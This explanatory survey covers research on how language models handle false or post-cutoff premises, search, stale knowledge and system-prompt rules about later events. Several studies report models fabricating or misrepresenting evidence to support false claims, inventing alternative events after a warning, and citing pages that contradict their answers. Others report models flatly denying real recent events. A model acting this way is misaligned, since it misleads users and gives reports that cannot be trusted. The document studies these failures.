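GPT-OSS 20B almost always declined when asked whether an invented thing exists, but it accepted the premise 80% of the time when asked where the thing is. The model could apparently tell that the names were doubtful, but it didn't use that ability when asked about location. Larger models weren't reliably better. Qwen 3 32B failed on 43% of the "where" questions, compared with 16% for the 14B version.

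One of the invented events was the "Delta Air train crash". Gemma 3 12B placed it in North Tarrytown, New York, and also called it the "North Tarrytown train disaster". Mistral 7B first wrote that this was not a widely known incident, but then described another invented event, a 2017 collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport. A warning like this is much less useful if the model follows it with an invented alternative. Jung and Gonen inspected 64 replies in which models had declined and found false or made-up claims about related things in 11 of them.

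The models that most often declined to answer questions about invented things also tended to decline more often about well-known real ones. Across models and question types, the rate of declining for invented things correlated much more strongly with the rate for rare real things (0.78) than with the rate for common ones (0.31). A model may therefore treat real news from after its cutoff as invented, because it is just as unfamiliar.

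### Plausible inventions

Whether a model accepts an invented event depends partly on how believable the event is. For *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) wrote 1,104 questions in German that each falsely placed a party leader at another party's conference. One question is whether the audience failed to applaud after Lars Klingbeil, a leader of the center-left SPD, spoke at the center-right CDU's conference. Half of the questions involved an ordinary conference activity, such as a speech, and half an unlikely one, such as karaoke or a magic show.

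Each model answered every question three times, and seven annotators sorted the replies. GPT-4o rejected the false premise in 84% of its replies and accepted it in 10%. Llama 3 8B rejected it in 16% and accepted it in 50%, while Mistral 7B accepted it in 92%. The remaining replies were too vague to count as either.

GPT-4o accepted 18.1% of the ordinary activities but only 1.9% of the unlikely ones. It also rejected 91% of the premises that paired the far-left party Die Linke with the far-right AfD, but only 70% of those that paired Die Linke with the SPD, which is politically much closer to it.

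Wording had less consistent effects. The researchers used 23 trigger words and phrases of seven kinds, and no kind was reliably more deceptive than the others. Adding a negation or a word like "possibly" made no significant difference to GPT-4o. Llama 3 8B rejected 21% of the premises in plain questions but only 9% in questions with a word like "possibly".

A model can reasonably consider whether an event is plausible, but if it relies on plausibility, it will reject surprising real events, such as the capture of Maduro, and accept mundane invented ones, such as a postponed parade in Port Ellery.

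Sieker and colleagues chose blatant falsehoods that they expected people to reject, so their questions mostly test whether a model uses what it knows about German politics. But the questions don't identify the conference, and a model can't know who will speak at one held after its cutoff. GPT-4o replied in one case that Klingbeil had given no such speech, explaining that leaders rarely speak at a rival's conference. That explanation justifies strong doubt, but not quite a flat denial. The researchers treated only a rejection as ideal, so a model got no credit for saying it couldn't confirm the speech.

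### Does reasoning help?

A model that reasons step by step before replying has more chances to notice a false premise. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested this with about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge. The study phrased each claim in five ways, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article that supports the claim with citations. It compared six models with reasoning turned on and with it off or minimal.

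Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but the models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims. When the user demanded an article with citations, the models failed to challenge 37% to 70% of them. If this pattern holds for invented events, a request such as "Write a report on the postponement of the Port Ellery parade, with sources" is more likely to produce a false account than a simple question about the postponement.

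With reasoning, Qwen 3 8B disagreed with 67% of the false claims, up from 55%, but agreed with only 70% of the true ones, down from 77%. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on both kinds of claim, so this trade-off isn't inevitable.

The researchers also read 240 replies in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim. In 57% of these cases, the model's reasoning expressed uncertainty. The model then usually made small errors while gathering support for the claim, built on them and reached a confident conclusion. It left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts in 43% of cases and fabricated evidence in about 12%, almost always because the user had asked for a written piece.

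Reasoning also made the models less likely to give a neutral reply. That may help with a medical myth, but a neutral reply is often right when an event is newer than the training data. These claims all had verdicts from experts, scientific papers or Wikipedia, so the experiment mostly tests how well models use available knowledge rather than what they do without it.

### Events that no model could know

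Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *NEOQA*, had GPT-4o write 15 fictional timelines of ten events each, along with news articles about the events, so that models could not rely on knowledge from training. They gave models the articles and asked multiple-choice questions, each with seven options, including that the question was unanswerable.

In one timeline, a blogger questions whether a certification program for ethical sourcing is robust enough. One test question assumes she raised doubts about the program's cost, which contradicts the articles. Another assumes she raised doubts about its ability to address exploitative labor, which the articles don't support. The correct choice for both is "Unanswerable".

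Qwen2.5 32B, which had the best overall score, correctly answered 79% of the ordinary questions that required combining two facts. But it chose "unanswerable" for only 39% of the questions with a contradicted premise and 27% of those with an unsupported detail. In a smaller sample, GPT-4 Turbo correctly answered 88% of the ordinary questions and identified 15% of each kind of faulty question. These models are old, and current ones would probably do better.

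The unsupported detail is the closer match to a post-cutoff premise, since the available evidence neither confirms nor refutes it. But the models had articles to compare with the question, so the findings apply mainly to a model that has already run a search and has to notice that the search results don't quite match what the user said. They don't show how a model judges an event from memory.

In a side experiment, Glockner and colleagues took the articles away and offered four answers without the "unanswerable" option. GPT-4 Turbo still chose the right answer for 54% of the two-fact questions, compared with 25% by chance. The researchers suspect this is because a similar model had written the stories. One model can guess the details another would invent for a story about, say, a sourcing scandal. A second model that checks an invented answer only for plausibility can therefore accept it.

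*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on claims about events after a cutoff. The study tested GPT-4o-mini, whose training data ends in October 2023, on claims about eight later events, including the Paris Olympics and the collapse of a bridge in Baltimore. GPT-4o wrote 240 false claims, and the researchers collected 40 true ones from news outlets and official sources. GPT-4o-mini rated how believable each claim was from 1 to 7, while playing the part of 50 different American adults.

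The model's ratings averaged 4.03 for the true claims and 3.25 for the false ones. In a separate step, the model reported what it was basing its judgment on. For 122 of the false claims, it reported relevant general knowledge of the topic, and it rated these 1.27 points below the true claims. For 108 others, it reported no reliable factual basis, and the difference shrank to 0.28 points, so the model could barely distinguish these claims from true ones.

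Telling the model to consider whether a claim was accurate "to the best of your knowledge" made no difference overall, which is unsurprising if the model lacks the knowledge. Describing persuasion strategies common in misinformation, such as appeals to fear, and adding a reminder that persuasive wording doesn't make a claim false did help. For the 108 claims without a factual basis, this widened the difference from 0.28 to 1.66 points. When Gemini 2.5 Flash received the strategies without the reminder, its ratings of true claims fell but its ratings of false ones did not.

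This method depends on how a claim is written, so it would probably help little with the question about Port Ellery, which doesn't try to persuade. Guo and colleagues also measured ratings of stated claims. A model that rates a claim 3 out of 7 might still accept it without comment as the premise of a "why" question, as GPT-OSS 20B did with invented places and events.

### False stories and chatbots with search

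Most popular chatbots can now search the web, and they resist false stories fairly well. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test that NPR ran with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. NPR and NewsGuard chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story they wrote a neutral question, like "did this happen?", and a leading one, like "why did this happen?" In mid-July they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude all 30 questions.

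On average, the chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time. All six challenged the premise of a leading question about why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled in June.

To count as a debunking, a reply had to challenge the story at the start, analyze it accurately and reach the right conclusion. Meta AI failed on a question about thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the story to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. A reader who stopped before then would have taken the story as fact.

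The three-quarters figure combines neutral and leading questions, so it doesn't show how much harder the leading ones were. It also comes from stories that had spread widely enough for NewsGuard to fact-check them. A search can find a rebuttal of a story like that, but not of the Port Ellery parade, because nobody has written one.

Invented stories that have spread widely pose a different problem, because published articles support them. NewsGuard found that Copilot repeated a false claim about a petition in Taiwan with eight million signatures and cited a site that the French government's agency for detecting foreign interference says is run by employees of Chinese state media.

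### Guessing and accepting are different habits

Leading models also differ greatly in how often they guess when they don't know a fact. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test in which a model can answer a factual question or decline. Its "hallucination rate" is the percentage of wrong answers among all the questions that a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined. In September 2026 this rate was 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort.

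A model can have a low rate without knowing much, since one that declined every question would score 0%. On a results page from about the same time, Artificial Analysis lists the lowest rate as 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

A model could do well on this test and still accept an invented event, because the test doesn't concern premises. For example, the reply "I don't know why Port Ellery postponed its parade" avoids a guess but implies that there was a parade to postpone. Jung and Gonen found similar replies in their own test, where models declined to give a date or place but assumed that the thing existed. They counted these replies as declining, so their figures may understate how often models accept a false premise.

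### What a test of inventions rewards

These tests differ in whether a model could have recognized the falsehood and in whether they include true items for comparison.

| Test | What makes the premise or claim false | Could the model recognize this from its training? | True items included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sieker and colleagues | The politician wasn't at the rival's conference | Usually, from knowledge of politics | No |
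| Sathyanathan and colleagues | It contradicts established facts | Yes | Yes |
| Jung and Gonen | Nothing has that name | Only by noticing that the name is unfamiliar | Yes, in a separate comparison |
| Glockner and colleagues | It contradicts or goes beyond the articles | No, but the articles reveal it | Yes |
| Guo and colleagues | A model made it up about a recent event | Not for the 108 claims without a factual basis | Yes |
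| NPR | A government or its allies spread a false story | Often not, but a search could reveal it | No |

A model that rejects everything would get full marks on a test that contains only invented events, just as it would on a test that contains only false-premise questions. The version of ChatGPT that told Wired "That didn't happen" would have given the same answer about fictional invasions, and it would have been correct.

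The problem is easiest to see with a model that has no information about the events at all. Such a model rejects invented and real events equally often. Call that rate *r*, and let *q* be the share of events in the test that are invented. If the model must either accept or reject each event, the share of its verdicts that are right is

*qr* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*).

When every event is invented, *q* is 1 and the score is *r*, so the best strategy is to reject everything. When half are invented, the score is 50% whatever the model does. When 13% are invented, as in the sample of real conversations with false premises, the best strategy is to accept everything, which scores 87%. The best strategy changes only because the mix of questions changes, since the model is equally unable to tell real events from invented ones in all three cases.

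Glockner and colleagues use a score that doesn't depend on the mix. If *a* is a model's accuracy on answerable questions and *u* its accuracy on unanswerable ones, the score is

2*au* / (*a* + *u*).

A model scores 0 if it calls every question unanswerable, because *a* is 0, or if it calls none unanswerable, because *u* is 0. This score works well when the model has articles to consult. But if it were applied to accepting and rejecting events from memory, a model with no information that rejected a share *r* of events would have *a* = 1 − *r* and *u* = *r*, for a score of 2*r*(1 − *r*). That is highest when *r* is one half, so the model would do best by rejecting half the events at random.

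A fairer test would also give a model credit for flagging that it can't confirm an event, and would pair each invented event with a real one of the same kind from the same month. For example, the question about Port Ellery could be paired with one about a parade that a real town postponed that October. Without search, a model that has never encountered either town's parade should treat the two questions alike, and a confident verdict on either would be a guess.

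## Searching the web to check the premise

A model that can search can look up the Rent Notice Act instead of judging it from memory. It has to decide to search, write a query that would find the act, read the results, and rely on them instead of the 30-day rule it learned in training. If it fails at any of these steps, the tenant may get the same wrong answer as from a model that can't search.

### Deciding to search

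ChatGPT could already search the web on January 3, 2026, when it answered a question from Wired by denying that the United States had captured Maduro. Two days later, the Tow Center asked it the same question, and this time it searched and answered correctly. CJR argues that OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in between, so old training data can't fully explain the first answer. The more likely cause is *routing*, the process that automatically decides whether a question needs a search. Searches cost money and slow down the reply, so chatbots don't run one for every question, and the companies don't disclose how their systems decide when to search.

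One success two days later could have other causes, such as the greater amount of news available by then or the patch that Marcus suspected. But ChatGPT also contradicted itself that day when Republic World's reporter asked about the capture in different ways. A patch would be unlikely to work for one wording and not another, so inconsistent routing is the better explanation.

Perplexity's explanation also concerns routing. The company said its system had flagged Wired's question as "likely fraud". Wired nevertheless called the false answers "expected behavior" for systems with a training cutoff and reminded readers that chatbots often rely on outdated information. CJR objects that this makes users responsible for a choice they can't see or control. It argues that if a company advertises real-time search, failing to search on a plain question about current events is "a product defect".

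Both descriptions are partly true. A language model on its own has no information about that morning's news, so the gap was expected. But people use the whole product, including the search tool and the system that decides when to run it, and that product failed at something its maker advertises. The cutoff doesn't excuse the flat denial either, since a model can answer that it has no information about an event.

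Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, measured how often models search when they need to. The latest version of the study, with tests from August 2026, used 288 questions whose answers had changed since the models' cutoffs, such as who runs a certain company. The models could search up to twice per question but weren't told to. When they didn't search, they got every question wrong. The last column below follows from the other two.

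| Model | Searched | Answered correctly | Share of wrong answers given without a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5% | 68.4% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.0% | 60.8% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 71.4% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.9% | 66.2% | 18% |

Most of the wrong answers therefore came after a search. Kale's questions used phrases such as "currently" and "as of now", which signal that the answer may have changed. The tenant's question mentions the new law only as background and asks about something else, so the models would probably search less often when answering it.

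### Wording the query

Kale had annotators sort the wrong answers that models gave after searching. For three of the four models, 39% to 45% of these failures came from a badly worded query and 40% to 48% from outdated or poor sources. Only 11% to 16% occurred because the model misused good evidence. (The published percentages for GPT-5 add up to more than 100%.) One model, asked who was chief executive of the Open Knowledge Foundation in 2016, searched for "OKF CEO" without the year and named a later chief executive.

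The right answers were fairly easy to find. When Kale ran a Google search for each question and gave the same models a summary of the top two results, they answered 85% to 91% of the questions correctly. Part of that gain may come from Google's search engine rather than better queries.

A model may also include a user's mistaken belief in its search query. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested this with 200 small fictional worlds, each with about two dozen short documents. In some runs, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the model to check it. This made OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna 55.5 percentage points less likely to retrieve any document that supported the right answer, and its accuracy fell by 43.5 points. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the drops were 41 and 42 points. The test detected no effect on Claude Sonnet 5 or Claude Opus 5.

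Luna's queries often repeated the name the user suggested. Because the search tool matched keywords, the experiment can't show whether the model was looking for confirmation or just copying the user's words, but the effect on the results is the same. Copying is partly useful when the premise is post-cutoff, because "Rent Notice Act" is the best search term if the act exists. But if the bill failed, the same words may mostly bring up pages from the campaign for it.

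The model's memory can distort a query in the opposite direction. A model that trusts the older rule might search for "30 days' notice rent increase" and find many older pages that confirm it. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) found that more than half of the queries from AI search agents started from the models' own guesses rather than from retrieved information. Such guesses are often right about older facts, so the paper's test uses 335 questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Without search, every model answered fewer than 2% of them correctly. With search, the models scored 25 to 40 points lower than on an older set of search questions, although both sets took people about the same effort.

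A model could reduce both distortions by running two searches for the tenant, one for the act by name and one for the state's current notice period, without mentioning 30 or 90 days in the second. Xiao and Yu tried a related remedy, telling models to look for evidence against the leading answer. When the user had suggested a wrong answer, this instruction raised the accuracy of the Chinese model GLM-5 by 30 points but lowered the accuracy of another Chinese model, MiniMax M2.5, by 10.5 points.

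### Reading the results

In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) studied what models do with results that contain the right answer. They collected 225 facts that changed after February 16, 2026, the latest reported cutoff among the models they tested. The facts include 62 changes to US drug labels, 52 financial facts, 47 transfers of athletes, 43 deaths, 13 changes from companies' regulatory filings and 8 reclassified chemicals. Each fact has an outdated value and a current one, so the researchers could tell outdated answers from other mistakes.

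They first tested GPT-5.6 Luna with OpenAI's own search tool. They then gave Luna and six open-weight setups the same ten saved search results for each fact, which always included a page with the current answer. The six were GLM-5.3-Flash, gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b, qwen3-8b, and gemma-4-31b with and without step-by-step reasoning. Every prompt gave the date. Some asked an open question, such as which club a footballer plays for, and others asked whether a statement was accurate.

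Search helped all the models. With the saved results, they correctly answered 86% to 95% of the plain open questions they didn't decline. But some often relied on *snippets*, the short extracts in a list of search results, without opening any page. Qwen3-8b did so 76% of the time and gpt-oss-120b only 2.6%. With OpenAI's own search tool, Luna searched every time but answered from snippets alone in 53.6% of cases.

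The next table combines the results for all seven setups with the saved lists. A citation is unfaithful if the cited page contradicts the answer.

| What the model read | Stale answers | Unfaithful citations |
|---|---|---|
| Snippets only | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Opened a page but didn't cite it | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Opened a page and cited it | 1.3% | 2.3% |

In one case, Luna had to check on August 8, 2026, whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. It ran a single search, limited to PayPal's own website and including Chriss's name. It received 18 results, opened none and replied that Chriss was the CEO, citing an old article on the company's site. Enrique Lores had taken over on March 1. Even an official source can be out of date, and including Chriss's name in the query had made an old page about him more likely to come up.

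Here the user's claim was out of date and Luna accepted it. In the tenant's case, the same habit could lead a model to reject a true claim. An old page on a state housing agency's website that gives the notice period as 30 days would seem to prove the tenant wrong, unless the model checks whether the page has been updated since September.

The table doesn't prove that reading pages prevents stale answers. Qwen3-8b read the least and was also the least accurate on open questions, so weaker models may both read less and make more mistakes. A separate experiment by Walters and colleagues is more convincing. They gave three models 50 outdated claims about athletes' clubs. When gemma-4-31b had to find the right page in the search results, it endorsed 14 of the claims, and it opened no page in any of those 14 cases. When the prompt included the page, it endorsed none. Gpt-oss-20b's endorsements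 fell from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50, but qwen3-8b still endorsed 8 of 49, down from 16.

Snippets can also mix old and new information. For 34 of the 47 transfers, at least one snippet named the new club, and for 33, at least one named the old club. The snippets contained the new wording in only 5 of the 62 drug label cases. A statute is more like a drug label than a transfer, because details such as its effective date may appear only on the full page.

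The order of the results also affects models' answers. Xiao and Yu gave models a page of results in which one document supported the right answer and another supported a wrong one. Nine of the ten models chose the wrong answer more often when its document came first, by 8 to 66 percentage points. The test exaggerates the problem somewhat, since models were limited to three searches or page views and had little reason to trust one document over the other. But a search engine may well rank a long-established page about the 30-day rule above a new one about the act.

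### When the old answer wins

Some models give the old answer even when the prompt includes a page with the new one. To find out why, Walters and colleagues examined the internal workings of three open-weight models as they answered questions about player transfers. In each prompt, the researchers listed some facts about a player, including the old club, and asked which club the player plays for. In a second version, they added the player's current Wikipedia page, which names the new club.

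A language model computes its next word through a series of layers. A method called the *logit lens* shows which words the model would predict if it stopped after a given layer. The researchers used it to score both clubs with and without the page, then averaged the change in each club's score over the upper third of the layers. A positive average means adding the page made that club more likely.

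| Model | New club, when the answer was right | New club, when it was stale | Old club, when the answer was right | Old club, when it was stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31b | +19.0 | +5.7 | −21.2 | −0.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +2.3 | +0.9 | −2.4 | −0.8 |
| qwen3-8b | +9.5 | +3.4 | −7.4 | −2.4 |

The scales differ between models, so only numbers in the same row are comparable. Even when a model gave the stale answer, the page had made the new club more likely. But it had not made the old club sufficiently less likely, and in gemma-4-31b it had hardly made it less likely at all. In the other two models, the new club typically moved ahead in the upper layers, but the old one overtook it near the final layer.

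Walters and colleagues emphasize this weak suppression of the old answer, which is clearest in gemma-4-31b. In the other two models, the logit lens shows both effects shrinking by about the same proportion, though a second method showed a greater loss of suppression. The comparison includes only 9 to 34 stale answers per model, and the researchers did not intervene in the layers to test what causes the failure. The prompts also stated the old club, so the page contradicted both the model's memory and its instructions. A user who repeats an outdated belief creates a similar conflict.

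A model that always preferred the page to its memory would sometimes be misled, because some pages are wrong. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) measured both risks in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means supplying a model with documents to use in its answer.) They collected true claims about events in 2024 and 2025, after all seven models' training cutoffs, and kept those that a model judged false from memory. They then gave the model accurate evidence and asked again. In a second test, they took older claims that a model had judged correctly and supplied false evidence written by GPT-4o. The last column is calculated from their results.

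| Model | True news still judged false after accurate evidence | Correct verdicts abandoned after false evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 3% | 69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 43% | 30% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44% | 60% |
| Mistral-7B | 64% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74% | 45% |
| Phi-4 | 75% | 51% |

Llama3-8B accepted nearly all the true news, but false evidence overturned more than two-thirds of its correct verdicts. It didn't accept all evidence so readily, since accurate evidence corrected only 31% of its confident mistakes about older claims. Phi-4 kept rejecting three-quarters of the true news, yet false evidence still overturned half of its correct verdicts. These models are old, and larger ones may do better. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was much better than the 8-billion-parameter version at balancing acceptance of true evidence with resistance to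 false evidence.

DeepSeek-v3 was also harder to correct when its first verdicts were consistent. When it had judged a piece of true news false in every repeated attempt, accurate evidence changed its verdict 47% of the time, compared with 68% when its verdicts had varied. A model that is confident in the 30-day rule may therefore be harder to correct than one that has never learned any notice period.

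A model's confidence after a search also doesn't show that the search worked. Kale found that, on questions about older facts, the typical gap between models' stated confidence and their actual accuracy was 8–14 percentage points without search and 17–27 points with it, mostly because the models became overconfident.

### What an empty search shows

If the model searches for the Rent Notice Act and gets no results, it first needs to check whether the search worked. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying how companies' AI agents should behave, distinguishes an "empty match", where a lookup worked and found nothing, from a "lookup error", where it failed. A search that times out provides no evidence about the act, so the model would mislead the tenant by writing that it "found no record" of one.

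How much a search can show depends on what it covered. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title. If the phrase is missing from the official index of all papers, the answer is no. If it is missing from the top 20 search results, or from an index of only the main part of the conference, the answer is unknown. Treating a missing search result as a no is the closed-world assumption again. A search engine also has something like a cutoff, because it can't return pages it hasn't yet indexed.

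Models often miss this distinction. Min and colleagues gave three fairly small models questions of this kind without explaining the rule. When the evidence was incomplete, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly answered "no" 41% of the time, Qwen3.5-9B 37% and Gemma-4-12B 76%. Stating the rule and asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced these rates to 12%, 28% and 25%. The models did worst when they had to infer from the type of source that it was incomplete, as they usually must with a page of search results.

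The strength of an empty result depends on how likely the search was to find the event if it had happened. Call that chance *d*. If the event didn't happen, the search should find no genuine report of it, so by Bayes' rule

odds after an empty search = odds before × (1 − *d*).

In the earlier example, the tenant's question raised the chance that the act had passed to about 69%, or odds of 20 to 9. Every event in the table starts at those odds so that only *d* differs. The values of *d* are invented.

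| Event and search | *d* | Chance that it happened, after an empty search |
|---|---|---|
| The act passed 20 minutes ago; web search | 5% | 68% |
| Port Ellery postponed its parade last month; web search | 40% | 57% |
| The act passed two months ago; web search | 80% | 31% |
| The act passed two months ago; search of the state's complete register of new laws | 99% | 2% |
| US forces captured a president three weeks ago; web search | 99.9% | 0.2% |

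In the first minutes or hours after an event, an empty search shows almost nothing, because few outlets have reported the news and search engines may not have indexed their reports. For an obscure event, an empty search may show little even after a month, because perhaps only a local newspaper or a social media page ever mentioned it. But if a huge event had happened weeks ago, thousands of pages should mention it, so finding none is good evidence that it didn't happen. In April, ChatGPT argued that Maduro's capture would have produced an enormous number of reports. That argument would have been sound if ChatGPT had searched properly and found none.

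The two rows about the act two months later differ only in where the model looked. *GroundEval* (2026), a test for AI agents that work with company records, scores where an agent looked as well as what it answered. One question is whether anyone wrote a report after a certain incident. An agent gets full credit for "no" only if it has checked the places where such a report would be, and a single empty result isn't enough. For the tenant, that means checking the legislature's website as well as the news. Repeating a web search in slightly different words adds much less, since it will miss most of what the first search missed.

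A search for an invented event usually returns something. A search for Port Ellery's lantern parade would bring up parades in other towns, and a model could build an answer from those. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine older models on false-premise questions, with Wikipedia as the source. On average, the models correctly withheld a direct answer 69.6% of the time without search and 60.7% with it. One very small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for more than half of the drop, and without it the averages are about 68% and 64%. The models did better when the results contained evidence directly against the premise, but a search is unlikely to find a page saying that Port Ellery held no parade.

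Jung and Gonen noticed that web search often helps commercial chatbots decline questions about invented things, probably because the search finds no match for the name. They also used a web search to check their own list of invented things, and it flagged 4.6% of them as real.

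## What developers tell their models to say about later events

A developer can try to prevent false rejections by telling a model what to do when a user mentions something it has no record of. In the Claude apps, these instructions appear in the system prompt. Anthropic's *System Prompts* page collects dated versions from July 2024 to April 2026, so readers can see how the company changed the instructions.

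| Date and model | Stated cutoff | Instruction about later events |
|---|---|---|
| July 12, 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | April 2024 | Answer as a well-informed person from April 2024 would |
| September 9, 2024, same model | April 2024 | Also, never call such events "unverified or rumors" |
| October 22, 2024, new version of Sonnet 3.5 | April 2024 | Never imply that they are inaccurate; discuss them without confirming or denying them |
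| February 24, 2025, Sonnet 3.7 | October 2024 | Tell the user that Claude can't know either way |
| May 22, 2025, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | Neither agree with nor deny claims about them |
| September 29, 2025, Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | Search the web |
| November 19, 2025, same model | January 2025 | Avoid agreeing or denying; suggest turning on search |
| April 16, 2026, Opus 4.7 | January 2026 | The same, and state explicitly that Claude often can't know |

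### From rumors to searches

Every later version also includes the well-informed person from the past. But such a person might well call surprising news a rumor, and Claude had presumably been doing so by September 2024, when Anthropic prohibited it. The prohibition usefully distinguishes "I can't verify that" from "That is unverified." The first properly flags the model's own limit, while the second sounds like a remark about the evidence in general, when it may be only the model that has failed to verify the event.

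The October 2024 version came out two weeks before the US presidential election and also told Claude not to speculate about elections in progress. It let Claude discuss a later event "as presented", without repeating the cutoff date each time, much like the listener who goes along with a premise for the sake of the conversation. This permits a flag or a conditional answer, but also a reply that a user could easily mistake for a direct answer. If Claude discussed the Rent Notice Act's 90 days without an "if" or a mention of its cutoff, the tenant would reasonably conclude that the act exists.

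In 2025, two other instructions worked against the rule. From May, Anthropic told Claude that a message "may contain a false statement or presupposition" and that Claude should check if uncertain. A model without search can check only its memory, which isn't enough to tell a new law from an invented one. From July 31, Claude was also supposed to point out a "lack of evidence" when someone presented an unverifiable claim. This was meant to stop Claude from automatically agreeing with dubious theories, but a model without search can't verify a post-cutoff premise either, so a model that followed the instruction literally would do roughly what Anthropic had prohibited in September 2024. Neither instruction appears in the prompt for Sonnet 4.5.

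That prompt, from September 29, 2025, has the most useful rule of the series. Claude was to search without asking permission, especially for "specific binary events" such as deaths, elections, appointments and major incidents. The list covers Cheney's death and Maduro's capture, both of which ChatGPT later denied. Claude was also not to draw overconfident conclusions from search results or a lack of them. Unlike the other rules, this one can lead to a well-supported direct answer or rejection, because the model gets new evidence.

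The search rule lasted seven weeks in the published prompt. Anthropic then replaced it with a suggestion that the user turn on search, but this probably doesn't mean Claude stopped searching. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, describes asking a newer model, Claude Fable 5.1, about a rule missing from its published prompt. The model replied that separate, unpublished blocks of instructions follow the core prompt when features such as web search are on. A model can be wrong about its own prompt, but its answer would explain why the published text since November 2025 reads as if search were off. The unpublished instructions probably matter more than the published prompt in chats with search.

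In February 2026, Anthropic made a smaller correction with Opus 4.6. Several earlier versions included instructions about news "that occurred after this cutoff date", which implies that the news is real. The model can't determine whether it is. Anthropic changed the wording to news that "occurred or might have occurred".

### Inserting a single fact

A developer can also put news in the prompt. In May 2025, Anthropic added a statement to Claude's prompt that Donald Trump had defeated Kamala Harris in the 2024 election, had taken office on January 20, 2025, and was the current president. Anthropic instructed Claude to mention this only when relevant. A model with this statement in its prompt can directly answer a question such as "Why did Harris lose?" even if it learned little about the election in training.

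These events all happened before the stated cutoff, the end of January 2025. The prompt probably includes them anyway because Claude Sonnet 4's knowledge of the news drops sharply in December 2024, before the inauguration, while years of older text name Joe Biden as president. Adding a sentence to the prompt is an easy way to prevent a mistake that many users would notice.

Training cutoffs don't fully explain which prompts include the statement. The published prompt for Sonnet 3.7 lacks it, although that model's knowledge ended in October 2024, just before the vote. The prompt for Opus 4.5, with a cutoff of May 2025, also lacks it, but the statement returned in February 2026 for Opus 4.6, which has the same cutoff. The prompts for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, whose cutoffs are August 2025 and January 2026, omit it again. Their training data covered at least six months of Trump's presidency,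 so leaving the statement out made sense. It may have returned for Opus 4.6 because that model made more mistakes about the election, or because someone reused an older template.

Inserted facts cover only the events that developers thought to include. Developers know years ahead when a US presidential election will take place and that people will ask about it. On January 18, 2026, Anthropic revised the prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, whose training cutoffs were a year earlier. Maduro's capture, Machado's Nobel Prize and the election of a new pope had all happened since those cutoffs, but the 2024 election was still the only news event in either prompt. A longer list would have helped with those three events, but no practical list would include a state's new rule on rent notices.

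An inserted fact can also go out of date. The date of the inauguration will always be correct, but "current president" will be wrong once someone else takes office. Until the company edits every prompt that contains the phrase, the model may rely on its developer's false statement over a user who tells it about the new president.

### The September 2026 prompt for Claude Fable 5.1

Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) describes the cutoff in more detail. It gives the end of June 2026 as the date after which Claude can't answer reliably, so the model doesn't have to guess. Software fills in the current date at the start of each chat. Willison points out that this date appears only once, a few lines from the end of the prompt, and that this makes sense for caching. A company can process the long, unchanging text before it once and reuse the result for many users.

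The paragraph's wording implies that it applies only to chats without search, since Claude is to suggest "enabling web search". The table shows which of the four replies each instruction permits when a user's question may assume an event after June 2026.

| Instruction to Claude | Replies it permits |
|---|---|
| Answer as "a highly informed individual in Jun 2026" would if talking to someone from today | A conditional answer or a flag; a rejection only if knowledge from June 2026 rules the premise out |
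| Acknowledge that it often can't know whether a possibly later event happened | A flag |
| For current facts, such as who holds an office, give the latest information it has and note that this may be outdated | A direct answer with a warning, if the question doesn't assume a recent change |
| Point out any name, figure or other fact it can't verify when stating it | A flag, alone or with a conditional answer |
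| Admit that it doesn't know a detail, rather than guess | A flag, or an "I don't know" that leaves the premise unchallenged |
| Neither confirm nor deny later claims that it can't verify without search | A flag or a conditional answer |
| Point out wherever its knowledge could be out of date, and refer the user to web search | A flag, alone or added to another reply |

The first instruction prevents many false rejections. Someone in June 2026 who received a message from that December would expect there to be new laws they didn't know about, so they wouldn't deny the Rent Notice Act just because they hadn't heard of it. But well-informed people also doubt surprising news, so for an event like Maduro's capture the model needs the rule that it "neither confirms nor denies".

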